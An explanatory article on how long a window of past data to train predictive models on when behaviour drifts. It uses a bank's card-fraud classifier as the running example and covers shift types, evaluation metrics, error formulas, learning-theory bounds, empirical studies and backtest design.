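# Training Predictive Models Only on Recent Data When Behaviour Changes Over Time

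## Training windows, changing data and the measures used

A predictive model uses recorded facts to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Its builders fit it to past cases with known outcomes and then apply it to later cases, so the method depends on the later cases resembling the earlier ones. When behaviour changes over time, the resemblance weakens, and builders often respond by fitting the model only to cases from the last few weeks, months or years. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, name fraud detection, network intrusion, health monitoring, financial markets and machine maintenance among the fields where data change in this way.

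Card fraud is a convenient running example because both customers and fraudsters change their behaviour. According to *Machine learning for credit card fraud detection*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, customers change their spending habits and fraudsters adopt new techniques as old ones stop working. The example used here is a bank that scores its card payments every month and flags the ones that look fraudulent.

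### From past payments to flagged ones

The bank's records hold one row per past payment. Each row contains the inputs (the amount, the time, the shop and some information about the customer's habits) and the outcome, a label of fraudulent or genuine. Training searches for a rule that links inputs to labels with as little error as possible on those rows. The resulting rule is called a classifier.

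The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system* works through a small example on simulated data. The training set is one week of 67,240 payments, including 598 frauds. The classifier is a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the training data. One question is whether the amount is above 218.67. The simulation's own rule used 220, but the tree's threshold was estimated from a sample, so it is close rather than exact. The questions sort each new payment into one of a few groups, and its score is the share of frauds among the training payments in that group. The largest group held 236 frauds and 66,498 genuine payments, so every new payment in that group scores 236/66,734, or about 0.0035.

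To turn scores into decisions, the bank sets a decision threshold and flags every payment that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but inconveniences a larger number of honest customers.

### The training window and its dates

The training window is the past period whose cases the bank uses to train the model. Suppose a new model goes into use on 1 July 2026, its deployment date. Customers take a while to notice and report fraud, so on that day the bank does not yet know which June payments were fraudulent. May is therefore the latest month it can use, and a twelve-month training window runs from June 2025 to May 2026. June 2026 is a gap, and July is the first month the model scores.

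By the next retraining, on 1 August, the labels for June 2026 have come in, and the bank adds that month to the training data. With a sliding window, it also drops June 2025 to keep the length at twelve months. With all-history training, it keeps every earlier month, so the window grows. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) describes a fraud classifier that its operators update every day, using a sliding window of a fixed number of recent days.

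Model age is the time between the end of the training window and the test period. The July model is one month old when it scores July's payments. If the bank never retrains, the model is six months old by December. No model in this setting starts at age zero, because labels take time to arrive. The Handbook's example trains on data from 25 to 31 July 2018, leaves out the following week, and tests on 8 to 14 August. The Handbook acknowledges that a one-week delay is simplistic, since some frauds stay undetected for months.

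The word "window" is also used, confusingly, for the recent period that many of a payment's inputs summarise. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation* computes each customer's number of payments and average amount over the last 1, 7 and 30 days and calls these periods windows. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018) uses "sliding windows" of four and eight weeks to compute recent fraud rates as inputs. "Look-back period" is a better name for how far back the inputs of one payment reach, to distinguish it from the training window, which determines the payments used for training. A bank can train on five years of payments and describe each by its customer's previous 30 days. The two periods interact only at the start of the training window, where the first payment needs 30 days of records from before the window opens.

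### How payments and fraud change

Write X for a payment's inputs and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X, Y), that is, how often each combination of inputs and label occurs, splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) is how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a payment of that kind is fraudulent (or genuine). Temporal distribution shift is any change over time in their product, the joint distribution P(X, Y), so at least one of the two must change.

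Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, the bank's customers might start buying more from foreign web shops, while a foreign web purchase is no more likely to be fraudulent than before. A bank can measure this kind of change from the inputs alone, without waiting for labels. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) reports such measurements for Belgian card payments between March and May 2015.

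Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), and European payment fraud is a current example. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) and the European Central Bank jointly reported that strong customer authentication (asking the payer for two proofs of identity, such as a password and a code from a phone) still works against the frauds it was designed to stop, but that manipulation of payers is rising. A manipulated customer passes the check because the real customer is making the payment. A passed check is therefore weaker evidence of an honest payment than it used to be, and a model trained on older payments will tend to score these frauds too low. Concept shift is also harder to spot because, as *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) notes, a change in P(Y | X) can't be detected before the labels arrive unless P(X) changes too.

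The base rate, P(Y), is the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) point out in *Characterizing Concept Drift* that it changes only if P(X) or P(Y | X) does. Suppose criminals double the number of frauds at the bank without changing what they look like. A particular kind of payment that used to include 10 frauds for every 990 genuine payments, a rate of 1.0%, now includes 20 for every 990, or 2.0%. The chance of fraud given the inputs has therefore roughly doubled. A steady base rate does little to show that the types of fraud have stayed the same. The EBA reported that fraud was stable at about 0.002% of the value of payments in 2024, in the same release that described new types of fraud on the rise.

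The literature's terminology is inconsistent. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "virtual drift" and "sampling shift" among the synonyms for covariate shift, and "real concept drift" and "conditional shift" among those for concept shift. Webb and colleagues give "prior probability shift" as a name for a change in P(Y | X), while other writers use it for a change in the base rate. Khan and Sadaoui define real and virtual drift in the usual way, but their examples seem reversed, with holiday spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift.

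Shifts can also be gradual, with the new state replacing the old one over weeks or years. Webb and colleagues give the example of RFID chips in credit cards, which change the types of fraud that criminals can commit. The new types become more common as more customers receive the new cards, until everyone has one. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguish a period in which the old and new states coexist from a long series of small steps, but for a bank choosing a training window, both are slow replacements. When the two states coexist, the earliest cases of the new one are easy to mistake for noise.

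Khan and Sadaoui cite the COVID-19 pandemic and new market regulations as examples of sudden shifts. A recurring shift brings back an earlier state, as the holiday shopping season does every winter.

The remaining type of change is a one-off event, after which the old state returns. Webb and colleagues call it "blip drift" and distinguish it from an outlier, which is a single odd case, whereas a blip is a short run of cases that belong together. Their example is Cyber Monday, the day of online discounts after Thanksgiving. Because Cyber Monday happens every year, it is a one-off in three months of data but a recurring pattern in five years of data. No one can be sure that a change is a blip while it is happening, because a passing disturbance and a permanent change may look the same on the second day.

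### Recall, precision and the two areas

Suppose the bank scores 100,000 payments in July and 800 of them score above the threshold. The labels arrive some weeks later, and 500 of the 100,000 payments turn out to be fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 99,100 | 99,200 |
| All | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of frauds that the model flags, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are frauds, here 400 of 800, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine payments that the model flags, here 400 of 99,500, or about 0.4%. Accuracy is not useful here because this model and one that flags nothing both classify 99.5% of payments correctly.

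Missed frauds are usually the expensive mistakes, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-based metrics* mentions contracts that require a company to catch at least one fraud in three. But recall, the share of frauds caught, is hard to estimate reliably because frauds are scarce. They make up 0.173% of payments in a widely used public dataset, according to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), and they come in bursts, with 37.5% of consecutive pairs of frauds falling within 60 seconds of each other. If frauds arrived independently at the 0.173% rate, a run of 1,000 payments would contain none about 18% of the time, and recall for that run would be undefined (zero divided by zero). Because frauds come in bursts, runs without any are even more common than this estimate.

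Precision has a different weakness, which is that it depends on the base rate. The Paypers reported from official figures that fraud made up 0.015% of the number of payments made in the first half of 2023 with cards issued in the European Economic Area. At that rate, the imaginary bank would have 15 frauds among its 100,000 payments. With recall still at 80% and the false positive rate still at 0.4%, the model would flag 12 of the frauds and about 400 genuine payments. Precision would drop from 50% to about 3%, even though the model would be no worse at telling fraud from genuine payments.

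These figures all come from one threshold, and changing it gives a new table. Plotting recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, from the highest score to the lowest, produces the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Threshold-free metrics* gives a more useful interpretation of AUROC, as the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine payment. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Its chance level is the base rate, which is 0.005 for the bank's July data, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 would be 60 times the chance level.

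AUROC and PR-AUC can rank models differently. On one week of simulated payments in the Handbook, a decision tree of unlimited depth had a higher AUROC than a tree of depth two (0.788 against 0.763) but a lower PR-AUC (0.309 against 0.496). The Handbook estimates that investigators at a real bank can check about 0.1% of payments, so performance at false positive rates above 0.001 hardly matters to them, yet most of the ROC curve covers those rates.

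Both areas depend only on the order of the scores, so they can stay the same while a fixed threshold starts to miss more fraud. The Handbook has a toy example with ten payments. The two frauds score 0.9 and 0.35, and the eight genuine payments score 0.45, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. A fraud outranks a genuine payment in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.875, and a threshold of 0.3 catches both frauds. To extend the example beyond the Handbook, suppose that a month later every score is half as high, perhaps because purchases of all kinds have become smaller and the model gives small amounts low scores. The frauds now score 0.45 and 0.175. AUROC is still 0.875 because the order hasn't changed, but only one fraud scores above 0.3, so recall has fallen from 100% to 50%.

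A bank that investigates the 100 highest-scoring cards each day would get the same alerts in this example, so the Handbook's remark that fraud scores "only need to be ordered" holds for that bank, but not for one with a fixed threshold. The difference matters when reading research on training windows, much of which reports AUROC. In *When the Past Misleads*, Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied how far back to train models that predict whether college students will re-enrol. They chose AUROC because they found it hard to choose a threshold that would stay meaningful as windows and data changed. That choice is defensible, but AUROC results alone cannot show what happens to recall when a threshold stays fixed.

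### Why train on recent data

The main reason to train only on recent data is that it better reflects current behaviour. If fraudsters have given up a trick, payments that record it bias the model towards a pattern that no longer holds. A bank has to test whether the gain from excluding older payments outweighs the loss of training examples.

The remaining reasons for training only on recent data would apply even if old data improved every prediction. Yao and colleagues mention the cost of storage and computing, and a bank pays for the computing each time it retrains its model. Khan and Sadaoui add that storing all the data is impractical when they arrive fast and without end. Sometimes the law also limits how long data can be kept. The European Union (2023), in its regulation on the information that accompanies transfers of funds, forbids keeping such information "longer than strictly necessary".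 A bank that has deleted its older records under a rule of this kind cannot train on them, even if its tests favour a longer window.

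## Why a shorter window can help or harm

Each score from the Fraud Detection Handbook's decision tree estimates the fraud rate in one group of payments, so the effect of window length is easiest to see in a single rate.

### Estimating a rate that drifts

Suppose a bank sees n payments a month from a group in which about 10% turn out to be fraudulent. It estimates next month's fraud rate for the group as the fraudulent share of the group's payments over the last W months.

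The estimate has a sampling error because it uses a limited number of payments. If we code fraudulent payments as 1 and genuine ones as 0, a single payment has variance v = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the average of nW independent payments has variance v/(nW). Doubling the window halves this variance.

There is also a drift error. Suppose the true rate rises by d every month. The newest month in the window is one month behind the month the bank cares about, and the oldest is W months behind. On average the data are (W + 1)/2 months behind, so the estimate comes out too low by d(W + 1)/2. The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of that shortfall:

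squared error = v/(nW) + (d(W + 1)/2)²

Let n be 500 and d be 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points a month.

| Window W (months) | Sampling part | Drift part | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000180 | 0.000004 | 0.000184 |
| 2 | 0.000090 | 0.000009 | 0.000099 |
| 4 | 0.000045 | 0.000025 | 0.000070 |
| 6 | 0.000030 | 0.000049 | 0.000079 |
| 12 | 0.000015 | 0.000169 | 0.000184 |
| 24 | 0.000008 | 0.000625 | 0.000633 |

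Windows of one month and twelve months give the same total squared error, about 0.000184, but nearly all of it is sampling error at one month and drift error at twelve. A four-month window gives the smallest total, 0.00007. The estimate is typically off by about 0.8 percentage points with a four-month window, and by about 1.4 with a window of one month or twelve. Every window from three to six months gives a total within 13% of the smallest.

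Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives the best window for other values:

W²(W + 1) = 2v/(nd²)

Here the right-hand side is 90 and W is about 4.2. When W is large, W²(W + 1) is close to W³, so the best window is roughly proportional to d^(−2/3), and drift that is eight times as fast makes it about a quarter as long. The best window also depends on the number of payments. With 5,000 a month instead of 500, the best whole number of months is two, and with 50 it is nine. Since a classifier normally trains on one window for all kinds of payment, a length that suits the common kinds will be too short for the rare ones. For a kind whose fraud rate stays the same, d is zero and every month the bank drops makes the estimate worse. Under pure covariate shift, this is true of every kind, because the kinds only become more or less common.

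The formula assumes the bank has labels up to last month. If it has to leave out last month because customers are still reporting fraud, the drift part becomes (d(W + 3)/2)². Four months is still the best window in the example, but its squared error rises to 0.000094.

It also assumes that the rate moves steadily in one direction, so the monthly changes add up and older data becomes less accurate. If the rate instead moves by 0.002 a month, up or down at random, many of the changes cancel. The expected drift part then grows roughly in proportion to W rather than to W², and the best window is about twelve months instead of four. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a paper on models that keep learning as their task changes, balances two terms of this form. One is proportional to W and the other to 1/W, so the best window is the square root of the ratio of their coefficients. To find its best window,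 a bank therefore needs to know both how much its fraud rates move in a typical month and whether they tend to keep moving in the same direction.

### A sudden break

Now suppose that the quantity the bank is estimating holds still, jumps once by b, and holds still again. The bank has k cases from after the jump and is considering whether to add m cases from before it. The new cases alone give a squared error of v/k. With the old cases added, the squared error is

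v/(k + m) + (mb/(k + m))²

Let v be 1, so b is measured in standard deviations of a single case, and let k and m both be 10. The new cases alone give an error of 0.10. If b is 0.2, adding the old cases lowers the error to 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. If b is 0.6, adding them raises the error to 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.14, so the bank would do better using only the new cases.

The old cases stop helping when b² exceeds v(1/k + 1/m), which in this example means a break of more than about 0.45. That expression is also the variance of the difference between the old and new averages, so the threshold is one standard error of that difference. Analysts usually want a difference of about two standard errors, here 0.89, before they accept it as real. A break of 0.6 is therefore large enough to make the ten old cases harmful but too small to detect reliably.

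Keeping only some of the old cases can also help. With a break of 0.6, adding two old cases instead of ten gives an error of 0.093, slightly lower than adding none. The largest break at which old cases still help shrinks as new cases come in. With 100 old and 100 new cases, even a break of 0.2 is too large (the error is 0.015 with the old cases and 0.010 without), so old data are most useful shortly after a change.

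Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, questioned the standard practice of discarding all data from before the latest break. They considered a linear regression whose coefficients and noise level may change at some date, and split its expected squared forecast error into unavoidable noise, squared bias, and the variance from estimating the coefficients. Starting the window earlier never reduces the squared bias, but it does reduce the variance if the older data were no noisier than the newer data. The best share of pre-break observations is therefore larger when the break is small, when few observations have come in since, and when the noise increased at the break. Their proof requires the inputs to be independent of the noise in every period, which they concede is often unrealistic.

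The result is harder to apply than to prove. Pesaran and Timmermann ran each of their experiments on 5,000 simulated series, mostly with a break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. Using the full history worked best when there was no break, and did well when only the noise level changed. But it gave the worst forecasts of all the methods they tried when the coefficient that ties a series to its own previous value fell from 0.9 to 0.7. The method that estimated the break and then calculated the ideal share of old data generally did slightly worse than dropping everything before the estimated break. The calculation needs the date and size of the break, and both estimates were poor. In one experiment with a small break after observation 25, the estimated date averaged observation 16.

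The best window also changes with the time since the break. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested training windows of 100 to 2,000 cases on a model that flags unusual cases, during a sudden change. The model adapted more slowly with a window of 2,000 than with 100 but ended up performing better. A window of 1,000 gave the second-best final performance, with a much shorter delay than 2,000. The formula also implies that a long window does worse at first and better later. After 1,000 new cases, half of a 2,000-case window is still out of date, but once all its cases are new, it has the lowest sampling error of the windows tested.

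### Bounds for a whole classifier

Training a classifier means choosing one rule from a large family, which is a more complicated matter than taking an average. Learning theory nevertheless arrives at much the same trade-off. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, analyse the simplest procedure, which is to pick the rule that makes the smallest average error on the last m cases. Leaving out constants and minor terms, they prove that with high probability the expected error of this rule on the next case exceeds that of the best rule in the family by at most

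√(ν/m) + mΔ

ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family is. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Δ is the drift, the most that any rule's expected error can change from one case to the next.

The sum is smallest when m is proportional to ν^(1/3) × Δ^(−2/3), and the bound on the excess error is then proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). The drifting fraud rate gave the same exponent, −2/3. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) also derives it, for a drifting average used to estimate a model's current error. If drift becomes eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long and the bound doubles. If the family becomes eight times as flexible, the best window is twice as long, so a bank that replaces a small tree with a large one may need more history.

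No procedure can improve on this rate in general. Barve and Long showed in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that to keep the excess error below ε, drift must be at most of order ε³/ν. Halving the excess error therefore requires drift that is eight times slower. The limit is looser when the target rule changes over time but the labels always match it. For two simple families of rules, Helmbold and Long (1994) put this limit at order ε²/ν in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*. The cubic limit applies to fraud labels because they are noisy: of two payments with identical inputs, one can be fraudulent and the other genuine.

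Earlier work measured drift by how much the probabilities of the cases changed. Mohri and Muñoz Medina's definition counts only changes that affect the error of some rule in the family being considered. In one of their examples, two distributions barely overlap but have zero drift by this definition, because every rule in the family uses only the one input that has not changed. So even a dramatic change in a bank's payments is no reason to shorten the window if it affects only inputs the bank's model doesn't use.

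The bounds assume that cases are independent, but frauds arrive in bursts. They also assume that the drift between consecutive cases stays below Δ, so a single sudden break forces Δ up and makes the bound nearly useless. The family must have a finite VC dimension or satisfy a similar condition. Because the bounds cover the worst case and have loose constants, they show how the best window scales but not how many months it should be. The exponent also depends on how the drift behaves. *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) treats a related problem, how many recent forecast errors to use when setting the margin of error for the next forecast. The best number there grows as the 2/3 power of the record's length for ordinary gradual drift, faster for smoother drift and more slowly for rougher drift.

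A more practical difficulty is that the bank does not know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give an algorithm that chooses a window without estimating the drift. It starts from the newest case and keeps doubling the window until the results on the window and on its double differ by more than sampling noise. They prove that the resulting error bound is within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. If nothing has drifted, the error is close to that of using all the data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) uses a similar comparison to choose between models of stock returns. It estimates the error from stale data in a window as the largest disagreement between that window and any shorter one, after subtracting the noise in both.

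### Measurements on students, patients and rivers

Yao and colleagues tested the trade-off first on simulated data and then on college records. The simulation had 50 periods with 5,000 cases each and 19 inputs per case. They trained logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, on windows that reached further and further back, and tested each model on the final period. There were four scenarios:

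| Simulated change | AUROC as the window grew |
|---|---|
| None | Rose slightly, then stayed flat |
| Covariate shift only | Stayed flat |
| Concept shift only | Stayed flat at first, then fell steadily |
| Both | Fell, but by less than with concept shift only |

This agrees with the formulas, but the design makes long windows look less useful than they often are. A single period of 5,000 cases is already plenty for a model with 19 weights, so adding older periods could remove little sampling error. The design also understates the harm that covariate shift can do. The simulated outcomes came from a logistic model, so logistic regression could recover the right weights from almost any mix of inputs. A model of the wrong form fits best where its training cases are most common, so its predictions can get worse when the mix changes.

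The real data covered re-enrolment among 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in one southern US state between 2010 and 2021. Yao and colleagues tested models on each college's 2021 entrants, after training them on windows that ended in 2020 and started progressively earlier. As the window grew, AUROC hardly changed at some colleges, rose steadily but modestly at some, and rose and then fell at others. A U-shaped curve of error against window length can account for all three patterns. AUROC would change little if the available window lengths were near the bottom of the curve, rise if they were all before the bottom, and rise and then fall if they were on both sides of it.

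It is less clear whether concept shift caused the falls. To measure it, Yao and colleagues estimated each student's chance of re-enrolling from the outcomes of similar students, compared these estimates between the training and test years, and removed the part of the difference that covariate shift could explain. In a regression on pooled data from all the colleges, neither kind of shift had a significant main effect on AUROC. They then divided the training sets into thirds by size. In the largest third, greater concept shift was associated with lower AUROC (a coefficient of −0.54, p = 0.003). They attribute this pattern to small training sets giving results too variable to reveal the effect of shift. That is plausible, since sampling error dominates the formula when nW is small. But they split the data after the pooled analysis had found no significant main effect, and testing three groups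 makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needs repeating on other data.

They seem to have interpreted one result backwards. In the larger training sets, the interaction between covariate shift and concept shift was positive, which they take to mean that the two compound each other's harm. Because the outcome in the regression is AUROC, a positive interaction would mean less harm when both occur together. That would also fit their simulation, in which AUROC fell less with both shifts than with concept shift alone.

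A longer window can also help one group and harm another. In another simulation by Yao and colleagues, concept shift affected only one of two groups. As the window grew, AUROC fell for that group and rose for the stable one, because the older cases moved the shared model towards the rule that still held for the stable group. At the colleges, the gap in AUROC between groups defined by gender and minority status was wider where the groups differed more in concept shift (p = 0.002). No one group did worse at every college. Overall AUROC may therefore stay flat as the window grows even though it rises for one group and falls for another.

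At four hospitals in Oxfordshire, predictions of patient discharge improved with longer training windows, but the gains largely levelled off after 12 months. In *Predicting individual patient and hospital-level discharge using machine learning*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2024) predicted at noon each day which patients would leave within the next 24 hours. They trained separate models for elective (planned) and emergency admissions on windows of 1 to 24 months, all ending in January 2019, and tested them on the following 12 months.

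| Relative difference from a 24-month window | Elective | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 1 month | 8% | 5% |
| AUROC, 12 months | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| PR-AUC, 1 month | 24% | 10% |
| PR-AUC, 12 months | 2.1% | 1.6% |

For elective patients, the 24-month model had an AUROC of 0.871 and a PR-AUC of 0.658, so the one-month model had an AUROC of about 0.80 and a PR-AUC a little over 0.5. The short window would have seemed much less harmful judged by AUROC alone. Elective patients were also the smaller group, with about 1,400 training admissions a month against 3,900 for emergencies, and performance fell more for them when the window was shortened, as expected if sampling error was the main problem.

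Sampling error may not be the whole explanation, though. The one-month model was trained only on January 2019 but tested over a full year, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of having fewer cases from the effect of missing the other seasons.

Wei and colleagues separated the effect of recency from that of size by keeping the training window at 12 months and moving it up to a year further back from the test period. A gap of 12 months changed AUROC by only 1% for both kinds of admission, and PR-AUC by 5% for elective and 2% for emergency patients. Drift at these hospitals was evidently slow in those years, which explains why a second year of data did no harm. But when they applied their main models, trained on data up to January 2019, to patients from February 2021 to January 2022, recall for emergency patients was 50%, down from 62% in the original test year. Drift measured in stable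 years is therefore a poor guide to the window a model will need after an upheaval.

A study of rivers found nearly the opposite, over a much longer period. In *Empirical Evidence of the Importance of Data Recency in LSTM-Based Rainfall-Runoff Modeling*, Yu and Tolson (2025) used a neural network designed for sequences to predict daily streamflow from rainfall and temperature in 1,374 North American watersheds with records from 1950 to 2023. Streamflow is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome, but the question about the window is the same. They tested the models on data from 2011 to 2023. Training on 1995 to 2010 alone often worked as well as training on the full 61 years from 1950, and data more than 30 years old brought no benefit. When they compared 16-year training windows from different parts of the record, the models trained on recent data consistently did better than those trained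 on old data.

Yu and Tolson still had enough data after dropping old years partly because they had so many watersheds, which add cases just as a larger n does in the formula. However, increasing the number of watersheds from 220 to 1,100 clearly improved predictions for rivers outside the training set when the data were recent, but made little or no difference when the data were old.

### Conditions that may return

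The formulas assume that older cases are less like the present. That is reasonable for a rate that drifts, but it can fail when patterns recur. Suppose the fraud rate in the running example still rises by 0.002 a month and is also 0.05 higher every December. An estimate of this December's rate from the four newest months is too low by 0.055 and has a squared error of about 0.0031. An estimate from last December alone is too low by only 0.024, and its squared error is about 0.0008 even with its larger sampling error.

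A short sliding window can miss the holiday season entirely. If a bank deploys a model on 1 December 2026 and labels take a month to arrive, it can train on data through the end of October. A six-month window would then cover only May to October, whereas a twelve-month window would include December 2025.

Pesaran and Timmermann point out a similar problem with repeated breaks. If a second break undoes the first, the earliest data resemble the present but the data between the breaks do not. A training window has to run back without interruption from the newest usable case, so it can't include the useful early data without also including the misleading data between the breaks. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm would stop at the first disagreement and never reach the early data. Their guarantee still holds, but only relative to other unbroken windows.

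A longer window can also help a model learn about rare conditions, even in a field where recent data are better on average. In the doctoral thesis *Rethinking Deep Learning-Based Rainfall-runoff Modelling for Data-Rich Hydrology*, which includes the completed streamflow study, Yu (2026) confirms that older records added little and sometimes reduced performance. But in a separate analysis of peak flows, Yu found that very short recent windows may contain too few rare high flows for the model to learn from. Forecasts matter most during floods, but a typical score over all days gives floods little weight.

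Revolut, a financial technology company, faced the same choice when it built a general model of its customers' banking activity. *PRAGMA* (2026), the paper that describes the model, weighs the harm from outdated events against the risk that a model trained on too little variety will do badly on periods unlike its training data. Revolut chose 25 months of data, from 2023 to 2025, long enough to include every season twice.

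Keeping old cases helps with returning conditions only if the model can distinguish those conditions from others. The average in the formula combines December with the other months, so it is slightly wrong for both. A classifier that has the month among its inputs can learn a separate pattern for December without changing its predictions for the rest of the year. Without the month or some other sign of the season, the classifier mixes the months much as the average does, and giving older cases less weight will not enable it to distinguish them.

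## How to test the effect of window length

When Wei and colleagues compared hospital models trained on one month and on 24 months of data, the one-month model had fewer and more recent cases, all from winter. A backtest can separate the effects of these differences. At each simulated deployment date, the bank trains a model only on what it knew by then and uses it to score later payments. The procedure has six steps.

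1. Fix the test period and the end of the training window, and move the start of the window back. This varies its length.
2. Fix the length and move the whole window back. This varies the model's age.
3. Draw a random sample from the long window, as large as the short window, and train on that. This separates the amount of data from its date.
4. Repeat at many deployment dates.
5. Between each window and its test period, leave a gap as long as outcomes take to become known.
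6. Choose the model's settings and decision threshold inside each training window, never on the test period.

### Amount, date and age

Step 1 doesn't show why window length changes the error, because a longer window holds both more cases and older ones. Step 3 separates these two effects. In the earlier fraud example, with 500 payments a month and a fraud rate that rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, a three-month window gives a squared error of 0.000076 and a 24-month window gives 0.000633. A random sample of 1,500 payments from the 24 months, the same number as in the three-month window, would give 0.000685. Using older payments therefore adds about 0.00061 to the error, and the extra 10,500 payments reduce it by only about 0.00005.

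One random sample may give an unusually good result by chance, so the bank should average the results over several. If the base rate of fraud has changed, the bank should also match the number of frauds, not only the number of payments, because frauds are scarce. A sample from 24 months still contains two Decembers, so the comparison measures the net effect of adding older dates, including any benefit from their variety.

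Steps 1 and 2 hold the test period fixed because some months are harder to predict than others. When a bank follows one model from month to month, the test period has to change, and a falling score may only mean that the later months are harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time*, by Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, accounts for this by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the test period itself. Its example is a model that classifies American school portraits by gender. Around 1970 the model's accuracy was about 99% on its own training period and 77% on later ones, but the ratio was about 90%, so much of the fall came from portraits that had become harder for any model. Calculating the ratio requires labels from the test period, so it can help explain a fall only after the fact.

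### How many models the test needs

Suppose the bank has 60 months of labelled payments, from January 2021 to December 2025, and wants to compare windows of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. The first 24-month window covers 2021 and 2022, which leaves 36 monthly deployment dates. Training a model for each window at each date gives 144 models. A three-month model could be tested from April 2021, but the bank should compare windows only on months when all four can be tested. If labels take a month to arrive, the first test month is February 2023, which leaves 35 dates and 140 models unless the bank has a 61st month of data.

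Step 2 needs no further training because the bank can score later months with models it already has. For example, the model that went into use in January 2024 is six months older when it scores July 2024. For an extra age of 12 months, 24 test months remain. Step 3 requires more training. Taking one sample from each of the three longer windows at each date means training 108 more models, and taking five samples from each means training 540.

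Testing at a single deployment date would take much less computation than testing at several, but the result can mislead. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) reports macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. Training on the first 75% of the record and testing on the rest gave 0.80. Eight successive test dates gave an average of 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.06, so the single split's score was near the low end. EMDOT, a framework for medical records, automates this kind of repeated testing. Leaving one period at a time out of the training data instead measures how much a single unusual month matters.

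### Labels and settings

Investigators check a small number of alerts quickly, but Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) note that the labels for nearly all other payments arrive several days later. A backtest without a gap between the training and test periods therefore trains on labels that the bank didn't yet have. Using the labels in today's database can cause the same error if some frauds took months to surface. A bank that stores the date of each label can work out which labels it had on any given day.

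The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation strategies* applies the same delay inside the training window. For the model that goes into use on 1 July 2026, the window runs from June 2025 to May 2026. The bank can train on the first ten months, skip April, and use May to choose settings and a threshold. It then retrains on all twelve months and keeps the same threshold to measure recall in July. With a three-month window, this scheme leaves only March for training during tuning. Short windows would have this disadvantage in use too, so the test should include it.

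*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured the effect of tuning on the test data across 2,047 public datasets. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised AUROC by 0.040 on average, compared with picking a configuration at random. Some of that gain is genuine, because some configurations are better than others. Roth attributes about 90% of the gain to luck in datasets of around 2,000 rows, but only about 8% at 100,000 rows. Scaling the inputs with statistics from the whole dataset, an error that textbooks stress, changed AUROC by less than 0.005.

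If the bank picks the best of four windows by their average recall over 36 months, that average overstates the recall to expect from the chosen window. The bank can avoid this by holding out the last year until it has chosen a window, then testing the window on that year. Alternatively, it can choose a window at each date using only earlier results and score that choice on the next month.

### How random splits leak the future

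A common way to test a classifier is to set aside a random fifth of all cases and train on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this five times, using a different fifth as the test set each time. If the bank's 60 months of payments were split this way, the training set would include payments from the same week as test payments from March 2024, and often from the same run of frauds. The model would learn a new trick from some of those frauds, and recognising the others would raise its test score.

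Such a split is useless for studying window length. Every model is trained on data from its test period, so model age has no meaning, and old cases do little harm because many of the test cases are equally old.

Overlapping inputs make the leak worse. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) studied recordings cut into stretches of 700 readings. If each stretch starts one reading after the previous one, neighbouring stretches share 99.86% of their readings, and a random split puts near-copies of most test stretches into the training set. Starting stretches 100 readings apart instead of 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256 in 14 matched comparisons, although wider spacing also leaves fewer stretches to train on. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a customer pays on two successive days, the 30-day averages for the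 two payments share 29 days.

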